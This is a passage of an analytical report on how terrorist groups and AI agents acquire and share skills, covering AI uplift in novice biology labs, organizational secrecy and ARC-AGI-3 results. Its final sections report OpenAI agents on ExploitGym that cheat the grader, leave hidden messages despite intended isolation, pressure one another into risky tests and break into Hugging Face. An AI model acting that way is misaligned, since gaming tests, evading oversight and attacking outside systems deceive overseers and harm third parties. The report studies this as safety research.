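Breivik's case is weaker evidence than it looks. He learned by trial and error, the usual way to acquire tacit knowledge. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes learn without a teacher, but he still had to practice. Brent and McKelvey also chose his case because he succeeded. The two men behind the 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow, a doctor and an engineer, had far more education and failed. By Danzig's rule of thumb, mistakes also show up much faster in work like Breivik's than in biology, so he had more chances to correct them.

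In her article, Ouagrham-Gormley answers the kind of argument Brent and McKelvey make, though she does not name them. She accepts that experts can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but she objects to treating that part as the whole. She adds that a beginner cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, and that even perfect instructions have to be adapted to a particular place. The point about beginners bears on Brent and McKelvey's test of the three models, because the people who judged the answers could recognize an accurate one, and a novice might not.

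Jia and colleagues take a different approach and come closer to Brent and McKelvey's conclusion. Without denying that some skills are hard to explain, they ask how long each takes to learn, drawing on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
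| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that people who call all of this "tacit knowledge" treat several steps as one high barrier, when some of the steps are easy and misuse may not require the hardest. As evidence that ordinary people can manage the basics, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that some 7,500 students enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. Most of those students, though, had teachers and a working laboratory. Aum's biological programme got stuck at the bottom of the table because its members could not diagnose a failure they could not see.

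AI models may be better than experts at the relational kind of tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, was at first shocked when a 2025 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions meant to probe hands-on knowledge. He came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts, whereas a model can hold them all. Outside biology, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models wrote out the unspoken methods of expert tutors for novices to use. But tutoring by text consists entirely of words, which favours language models.

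### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant practical experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The volunteers worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

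The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions turned off. Everyone received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to find suitable methods, choose materials and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

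The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks, which used a harmless virus, together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
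| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed all the core tasks. In the full groups, no difference on any single task was statistically significant. There were signs of smaller gains from AI, though. Among volunteers who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

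Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had planned.

The low completion rate is also the trial's main weakness. Its designers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect of the 2025 models on average novices, but not a moderate one.

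More than half of the volunteers with no AI and no mentor managed to grow cells, a task at which believers in the tacit-knowledge barrier would have expected them to fail. Growing cells depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Far more volunteers failed at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in planning before the lab work starts, and the models often got that planning wrong.

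Yet watching other people seems to have mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video shows somatic skill that a written answer can only describe, and it is a plausible example of the erosion that Revill and Jefferson described. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think the models helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

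A few people did much better than the rest. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed the whole core sequence. Evidently the same few people succeeded at several tasks. An armed group that could pick its most able members, or an attacker who was unusually able, would face a lower barrier than the average novice.

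Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote about it for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. He reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also thinks such trials may understate what AI can do in practice, because volunteers are slow to learn how to use it. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, so more enthusiasm alone might not have helped.

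### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks. They concentrated on DNA assembly, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the other group. In the original count, 60 of the 77 people with AI had requested materials and 56 of those had requested the right ones, but only 12 had succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

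The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had requested several possible parts, with the right ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. On the new count, the 77 divide as follows:

| Outcome in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong parts or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

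Only the 17 people in the third row clearly failed for lack of hands-on skill. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, since those who planned badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who chose correctly were probably also more careful in general.

Their count partly supports both sides. The novices could not recognize the models' mistakes, as Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. But the knowledge they lacked could be written down, as Brent and McKelvey would have predicted, and better models should supply it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. This is evidence about the models' advice, and they describe trials of people using newer models as still to come. If they are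 right, the trial's estimate of how much AI helps is already out of date. The trial still measures what novices can do with the internet alone, which no earlier trial of that size had established.

The trial could not test Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about management. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and they set the tasks separately, so participants did not have to connect one stage to the next. They did not have to work in secret either. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, while Aum spent five years on its weapons. A longer campaign gives novices more time to learn, but it also allows more time for conflict within the organization.

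Even if AI makes novices much more successful at lab work, the overall danger might rise by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found novices five times as successful with AI. Skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, and very few people with such training have ever used it to attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents them. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about people who already have skills than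 about beginners.

In other kinds of violence, people still carry skills from place to place. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that people learn in war zones how to use a weapon under real conditions against opponents who adapt, which open sources and AI do not teach. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reports that men linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training. The rise began before those reports, so training in Ukraine may not have contributed to it. The general point agrees with what militants and police told Kenney about practical experience.

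### An attacker without hands

In these studies, a person does the work and AI gives advice. If an AI agent were itself the attacker, it would need people or robots to do any physical work, or it would have to choose a target it could reach entirely through computers.

AI agents depend on people even in well-funded, legitimate biology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 of its agents had found a new enzyme system by searching genetic data, it also said that human scientists did all the laboratory work. An attacking agent would have to find people who were willing to help or who did not know what they were part of. Skilled helpers would bring their own tacit knowledge, as recruits do for an armed group, but they would also be the most likely to notice that something was wrong.

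Unskilled helpers would face the same problems as Hong's volunteers, but an agent in charge might prevent some of the failures seen in the trial. The volunteers had to think of the right question, whereas the agent could ask for a photograph at every stage and decide what mattered. The trial did not test such an arrangement.

The agent would then need good judgement about what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. It gave each agent the evidence available at the time, hid the laboratory's decision, and scored the agent's choice against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from that decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that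 they had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark comes from a company that works in this field, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one. Still, the weakness looks much like a lack of the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes years to acquire.

Robots would only partly remove the need for human hands. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built and configured it, prepared and replenished its supplies, interpreted some results and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells. The expertise has moved from the person making the request to the people who maintain the laboratory, and an attacker would need access to both the laboratory and those people.

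OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes Sequitur Research's test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A good score would be weak evidence that the model could handle the breakdowns that AutoDNA's staff had to deal with.

Attacks on computers are different because they require no somatic knowledge. A command works the same whether an expert or a beginner types it, and the result often comes back within seconds, so an agent can quickly find out that something has failed. Much of the relational knowledge about computers is also already written down, because programmers discuss their problems online. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed no one to do physical work for them.

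The remaining barrier for such an agent is mostly local knowledge, of the sort Kenney calls *métis*. The agent would need to know how the target organization works, what its staff regard as normal and whom they would ask if something looked odd. Training on public text cannot supply all of this, since some of it exists only inside the organization. An agent would have to learn it during the campaign, as a human intruder does, though it could then pass it to other instances as text.

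## How secrecy, losses and policing slow learning

AI agents can share what they learn by copying text. People in an armed group run a risk whenever they share a lesson, because the police could discover the meeting, message or written record they use to share it. A group that avoids all such risks will have trouble learning from its mistakes.

### Secrecy against control

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders of hidden groups cannot fully control their members and also stay fully hidden. His argument is about control, but a group needs much the same messages and files to learn, and these can expose it.

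*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) models a leader who knows which target would help the cause most and an operative who will carry out the attack but does not know this. The leader can send the operative a message, but doing so makes the police more likely to identify someone and the attack more likely to fail. Either way, the operative chooses the target and may prefer a different one from the leader.

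If a message from the leader lowers an attack's chance of success from 60% to 45%, it is worth sending only if it makes a successful attack at least a third more useful to the cause. The leader has even less reason to send it if the operative is likely to ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a message explaining why the last attack failed.

Skilled recruits can be harder to control. Shapiro finds that those who are good at violence often want more of it than their leaders think wise. In 2005 leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi by letter to choose its victims more carefully or "people will start fighting us in the streets". The letter, which also ordered the recipient to a meeting two days later, ended up in an American archive of captured documents.

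Shapiro and Siegel (2012) explain in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* that leaders also need records to judge their own people, because the result of any one attack depends heavily on chance. Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, had caught malaria in Afghanistan. American border officers stopped him in December 1999 because he was nervous and sweating. A leader who knew only of the arrest could not have told whether Ressam was careless or ill. Leaders need a record of several operations to tell a bad operative from an unlucky one, and a group can lose that record if it exists only in the memory of a manager who is killed or captured.

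Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups and found that 25 mention records or other monitoring that could have helped the authorities. The memoirs probably understate how common paperwork was, because it makes dull reading.

In November 1986 French police found a large store of the Basque group ETA's documents in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. The next year French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure, so the group evidently still thought it needed such documents. ETA went on killing people for more than twenty years after the raids.

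PIRA seems to contradict the trade-off Shapiro describes. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations into cells, set up an internal security squad, trained members to resist interrogation and created a separate northern command. Shapiro accepts that this made the group more secure and more efficient without much loss of control. He argues that PIRA had adopted new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone (2014), in a review of the book, asks what that technology was and whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro thinks. PIRA may have kept control partly because it never became as secret as it planned. According to RAND, its members kept moving between cells that were supposed to be separate.

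### Losing skilled members

The damage from losing an expert depends largely on how much that person has already taught others. The arrest of an American engineer ended PIRA's missile project, but PIRA's mortars kept improving after police caught its director of engineering. A group also loses the expert's contacts and memory of what it has already tried, so it may repeat old mistakes.

Groups guard against such losses by training several people in the same skill. After Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's best-known bombmaker, the group trained more bombmakers and dispersed them, according to a study that RAND's researchers cite. Hamas lost an expert but may have ended up with a larger number of competent bombmakers. However, each trainee is another person the police could arrest or turn into an informer, and the group has to divide its chances to practise among more people.

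Terrorism analyst Dennis Pluchinsky found that after the arrest of their leaders, left-wing groups in Europe rebuilt with help from members who stayed active in prison and loyal supporters outside. Prisoners cannot practise technical skills, so these links probably did more to preserve a group's aims and contacts.

The most experienced attackers face the heaviest penalties. In the sample of 366 people in al-Qaeda and related groups that Shapiro used for *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, about 40% of the captured local operational leaders received life in prison or a death sentence, compared with 8% of support staff. Of 33 financiers and logisticians whom governments removed between 2001 and 2003, only one was killed. A group under this pressure may keep people who can raise money while losing those who know how an attack works. The figures come from public sources,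 though, and may miss support staff whom nobody identified.

### RAND's measures against learning

RAND's researchers suggest six ways to attack a group's ability to learn: limit its access to knowledge, keep useful new technology from it, remove the people who lead its learning, break connections among members, increase its learning burden, and deny it a safe haven. They call these approaches promising but do not claim to have proved that any of them works.

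Limiting access to knowledge is more practical for skills than for documents. RAND's researchers think some written knowledge spreads so easily that trying to block it is futile, and the radical environmentalists' openly published manuals support this view. The researchers see more promise in keeping groups away from experts, for example by discouraging weapons scientists from working with them. Aum's failure to hire a Russian chemical engineer shows how much a missing expert can matter, although nothing suggests that a government programme caused it. The researchers also expect arms controls to matter much less against groups that make their own weapons, as PIRA chose to do with mortars instead of looking for them on the international arms market.

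Technology helps a group most when it replaces practice. In 2005 arms makers were developing infantry weapons that did some of the work for which soldiers had needed long training. RAND's researchers think such designs would have spared PIRA its early trouble with rocket-propelled grenades, and they want manufacturers to limit who can use the new weapons. None of their five cases tests this measure. Hizballah's difficulties with its advanced missiles suggest that users still have a lot to learn even with good equipment. AI models that explain why an experiment failed also replace some practice, and filters on dangerous questions are a similar attempt to limit who benefits.

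The people who lead learning are often not a group's political leaders. Hizballah lost its leader in 1992 without any apparent loss of ability, whereas losing one engineer ended PIRA's missile project. Together with the Hamas case, this suggests that police do more damage by removing technical experts before their skills have spread.

Breaking connections between members stops them from teaching one another. The Red Brigades lost their general discussions of mistakes when they divided themselves into sealed compartments for safety. RAND's researchers warn that isolating units can also free them from leaders who discourage experiments. Some of PIRA's units were far more inventive than others, and isolating the units might have produced more variety. *One for All?*, an article on civil wars, argues that state violence against civilians believed to support an armed group makes the group more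 likely to split. A split severs connections, but each faction keeps its members' skills and chooses its own leaders, so the state may end up with several opponents.

To make learning harder, RAND's researchers suggest introducing several countermeasures at once, changing them quickly and varying them at random so that a group cannot work out what is defeating it. Single measures have a poor record. PIRA repeatedly redesigned its remotely detonated bombs after the security forces found ways to block them. The researchers cite no government that deliberately tried the combined approach. The closest case to an accidental trial is Aum, whose leaders dismantled equipment three times after arrests, a police visit and press reports that they had not expected, which delayed the cult but did not stop it.

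The evidence that a measure slows learning is strongest for denying safe havens. PIRA, Hizballah, Jemaah Islamiyah and Aum all used safe havens to experiment or train, and groups that had them were more willing to keep archives. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) reports that Shapiro calls al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before September 2001 "the exception that proves the rule". He argues that groups can no longer operate with such security and so cannot attack on that scale. After losing Afghanistan, al-Qaeda and its affiliates seem to have become less specialized. In the Madrid and Casablanca bombings, the same people apparently handled logistics and carried out the attacks.

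Yet the Madrid bombers killed 191 people, so losing a haven did not make the wider movement harmless. Shapiro's optimism also assumes that havens stay closed. The Islamic State later seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, and Hamas had governed Gaza for sixteen years when it killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. These cases support his view of why havens matter, but they also show how hard it is to deny them to a group, since taking its territory may require a war. RAND's researchers add that the kind of haven a group needs depends on the task. Small experiments need much less space and privacy than a training camp.

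RAND's researchers also discuss deceiving a group about its own results, so that a useless method seems to work or a good one seems to fail. They concede that news coverage would defeat this after most attacks. The police would also need to know how the group judges success, or the group might draw a conclusion that nobody intended. The researchers describe no case in which such a deception worked. Aum shows the danger of unintended conclusions, since Asahara mistakenly believed that American warnings were a trick, and this favoured his deadlier chemical programme.

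### Does pressure make groups more inventive?

*Tactical Diversity in Militant Violence* (Horowitz, Perkoski and Potter, 2017) examines why some groups use many tactics, such as kidnapping, hijacking and suicide bombing, while others keep to one or a few. Trying a new tactic distracts a group from what it does well and can get its members caught, so the researchers expected groups to take that risk mainly when government repression or competition from other groups threatened their survival. Potter made the same point in a lecture, saying "Organizations diversify under duress," according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson talk covers pros and cons of tactical diversification* (2015).

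Repression and competition were associated with more varied tactics in two datasets. The Global Terrorism Database lists individual attacks around the world, and Minorities at Risk Organizational Behavior describes organizations that claim to represent ethnic minorities. Researchers built the datasets for different purposes, so an error in only one of them probably did not create the result.

The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, since governments may crack down hardest on groups that attack in many different ways. To address this, the researchers added a model in several stages, the first of which uses ethnic fractionalization, a measure of how ethnically divided a country is. This helps because a group's choice of tactics can hardly change a country's ethnic make-up. But it settles the direction of causation only if ethnic divisions affect tactics solely through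 the pressure on groups. Divided countries may also have weaker governments or different kinds of conflict, which could affect tactics in other ways.

Resources are another possible explanation. Nicholas Miller, commenting on Potter's lecture, objected that the research did not account for differences in groups' domestic resources. A rich group can afford more tactics and may also attract more repression. Dunford (2018), in *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation Within Violent Non-State Organizations*, instead examines whether the mix of members in a group affects how readily it adapts. The measure of competition is also open to doubt. Polo and Welsh, in *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, point out that most studies infer competition from the number of groups in an area, although those groups may cooperate, ignore one another or fight. They argue that groups that fight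 one another have fewer resources to spare.

A group can also use more tactics without becoming more skilled. *The Diversification of Militant Violence*, by Perkoski and Potter, charts the Islamic State's use of a growing range of weapons and targets from October 2013. But the group was growing quickly, and a group that attacks more often will show more of the methods it already has. If one attack in ten uses an unusual method, the chance of seeing that method is 41% within five attacks and 99% within fifty, even if the group has learned nothing.

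Perkoski and Potter take no position on whether repression eventually defeats groups. They advise governments to strengthen their defences when they crack down, because new kinds of attack may follow in the short term. This advice seems sensible even if only part of the correlation is causal. RAND's cases also include clear examples of groups changing their methods to get around a particular defence.

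### Arrests, recruitment and the Iraq surge

Clauset and Gleditsch's growth model, in which attacks bring in recruits, gives another reason why the effect of arrests may not last. The model leaves out state action, but they infer from it that a government breaks the cycle of attacks and recruitment only if it both limits a group's growth and reduces its size.

If a group has ten cells and each needs 120 days to prepare an attack, the group can attack every 12 days. If the police stop all recruitment but arrest nobody, the attacks continue at the same pace. If they arrest five cells but the group still recruits one new cell per attack, the gap between attacks doubles to 24 days and then shrinks. The group is back to ten cells after five more attacks, or about 90 days.

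Arrests alone could slow the group if police removed cells faster than attacks attracted new ones. The calculation also treats every cell as equally skilled. Five new cells may restore the group's numbers in three months, but their members lack the experience of those in prison. A group can therefore recover its pace before its skill, and the dates of its attacks would not show this.

In the Iraqi provinces they studied, Johnson and colleagues found that the gaps between days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers first shortened, as in Afghanistan, and then generally lengthened. The change roughly coincided with the surge of 2007, when the United States sent extra troops. When the team numbered the gaps afresh from the turning point, the learning exponent became negative. With an exponent of −0.5, for example, a first gap of 10 days would grow to 20 days by the fourth gap and 30 by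 the ninth.

Part of this reversal comes from the method. For bombings, the team averaged all the gaps so far after each fatal day and placed a province's turning point where that average was lowest, usually ignoring the first fifteen events. This guarantees that later gaps are longer on average than earlier ones, but not that they keep lengthening or that the turning points fall near the surge. The average also changes slowly because it includes the long gaps from early in the war, so the real change may have begun before the calculated date.

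Iraq changed in other ways besides the arrival of extra troops. Many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, much as its leaders had feared when they wrote to Ramadi, and in August 2007 the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to cease fire. American forces later began to withdraw, which left fewer soldiers for insurgents to kill. Iraq may meet Clauset and Gleditsch's condition that insurgents lose both members and recruits, but the data on fatal days cannot separate the effects of these changes or show that the remaining insurgents had become less skilled.

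### Failed attempts as warnings

A failed attack is often the first thing outsiders see of a group that is learning. Jemaah Islamiyah set off unreliable bombs on Christmas Eve 2000, 22 months before its attack in Bali. In late 2001, Singapore arrested more than 30 members of a cell that was raising money for the group and helping to prepare an al-Qaeda attack in Singapore. The arrests stopped that plot, but the rest of the group carried on in Indonesia. In Tokyo, the police had samples of Aum's material in 1993 but did not test them until after the subway attack.

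Most groups that fail never become much better, so one failure is weak evidence of what will follow. A second attempt with a changed method is stronger evidence, because the group has probably tried to correct a fault. RAND's researchers recommend asking what a group could have learned from an operation, even one that looks foolish or harmful to its cause. They also warn that familiar indicators go out of date. Once PIRA could make weapons shortly before using them, estimates of its stockpiles became a much poorer guide to what it could do.

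When a bomb does not explode, the police can usually recover and examine it, while its makers have to guess what went wrong.

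## How groups of AI agents learn during a task

An AI agent attacking a computer system has to guess less often than an armed group does, because it can usually see the result of each action immediately. It still has to work out what the result means, and if it belongs to a group, its findings have to reach the other agents and remain available after it stops running. Armed groups face the same four tasks of acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. The best evidence on how AI agents handle these tasks comes from a set of video games that test one agent at a time and from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

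### One agent in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games whose rules and aims are not explained to the player. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the organization that built the test, the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little help. Each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one of a few moves. It has to work out what the moves do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who learns nothing along the way gets stuck.

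The score compares the agent with people who are also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. If h is that number and a is the number the agent needed, the agent's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap that limits the extra credit for beating people. An agent that takes 20 actions where people took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which later levels count for more. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between them.

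ARC Prize now tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, an agent carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and condenses the history when it grows too long. The scores below come mostly from *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*. Claude Fable 5.2's score in the standard setup comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

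| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none listed |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none listed |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none listed |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The same model does much better when it keeps its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted setup, even with the extra reasoning switched off. Remembering what it had already worked out helped the agent more than thinking longer about the next move. OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our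 ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the test software had been discarding that model's reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of the history, so the model kept losing what it had learned.

While learning a game, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects and the rules governing them, and it wrote multi-step plans in the same shorthand. In a separate trial that let it run its own programs, it played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, added rules for fighting and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

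### What a score of 100% leaves out

An agent can score 70% by finishing every level with about a fifth more actions than people need, or by matching people on the first four of five levels and never finishing the last. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average.

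Counting actions makes sense when most of the risk lies in each attempt, as it does for people who could be arrested every time they try something. But it ignores what it costs to run the agent between attempts. At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing.

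The games are also much simpler than the real world. ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. A player sees the effect of every move immediately, feedback that Aum's biologists lacked. An agent could master all the games and still be unable to tell why an attack with no visible result had failed.

The rise from 0.5% to 100% occurred across new models that developers released during those eight months, not within any one agent as it played. Developers may have trained these models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with earlier versions of the test. A Google model that received a puzzle as bare numbers named the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the colour code. The foundation now uses private games that differ from the published ones, which should make such preparation less useful.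 Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 made smaller gains on another private set of puzzles and did worse when the rules combined in less familiar ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues more generally that counting actions measures how efficiently an agent behaves, not whether its reasoning changes appropriately when the task does.

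Experiments on the published games give more evidence on whether an agent's knowledge can be passed on. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write out each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and revise it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on these games without the method and 95% with it, though the researchers let it replay games it had done badly on and kept the better result. Its weights did not change. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) gave the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash manuals that GPT-5.6 had written for the games, and Gemini scored 96%. The manuals covered the same games that Gemini played, so this is evidence that a model can use another's notes, but not that Gemini became better at unfamiliar games.

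### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages that others could read.

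In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were instances of a single unreleased OpenAI model, so nearly all started with identical abilities.

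The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact anything that was not public. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. OpenAI had chosen most of these by searching for agents that had used the board. To check how complete the set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in it. They therefore probably had records of most of the activity during those days, but they could read only a small part of them. They gave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of teamwork.

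### Pooling discoveries

Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a general way to produce the answer to any of the tasks, and another later confirmed that it worked. After three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Agents working alone might have made the same discovery, but each would have had to make it separately.

The agents then spent days on joint experiments. Each had a limited amount of computing, and some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. Agents with little computing left often volunteered for these, sometimes under pressure from others, so that the rest could use the results. In one case an agent described a risky test on the board, carried it out and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes or so, others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. PIRA also lost members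 to their own experiments, but the dead could not explain what they had done, whereas this agent had left a description of its plan.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. That seems likely, but nobody ran the same number of agents without a message board for comparison. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so some of the group's progress came from having more agents.

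Useful discoveries did not always spread to the rest of the group. At least three agents seem to have worked out a technique before the agent whose version others adopted. One of the three stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and neither of the others appears to have posted a ready-to-use version. The version that spread came with working code, and nearly 100 agents eventually used it or its successors.

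### Errors that spread

The agents' workspaces sometimes restarted without warning. One agent asked whether others had seen this, and others reported restarts too. An early theory was that memory shortages caused them, until agents reported restarts when plenty of memory was free. Another agent announced that the restarts followed a regular schedule and told others to prepare for the next one. The prediction failed, and other agents soon refuted the claim about a schedule. Eventually one agent built an automatic log of the exact time of each restart to help choose between competing explanations.

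The next restart exposed these mistakes, but a mistake about the grading lasted for days. The agents had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how each of them had obtained its answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the solution from the first evening would have earned a perfect score. Much of the later work was an attempt to get around the check the agents expected. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the grader worked.

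The agents could not easily correct this error, because each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer and did not report its grade to the others. Armed groups that use suicide attacks have a similar problem. The agents tried to arrange for information to reach the board after an agent had submitted, but had little success.

Much of this effort would not count as organizational learning under RAND's definition, which requires a benefit to the group. The agents became able to do things they could not do on 8 July, including breaking into Hugging Face. But their goal was a passing grade, which required none of those new abilities.

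### Dividing the work

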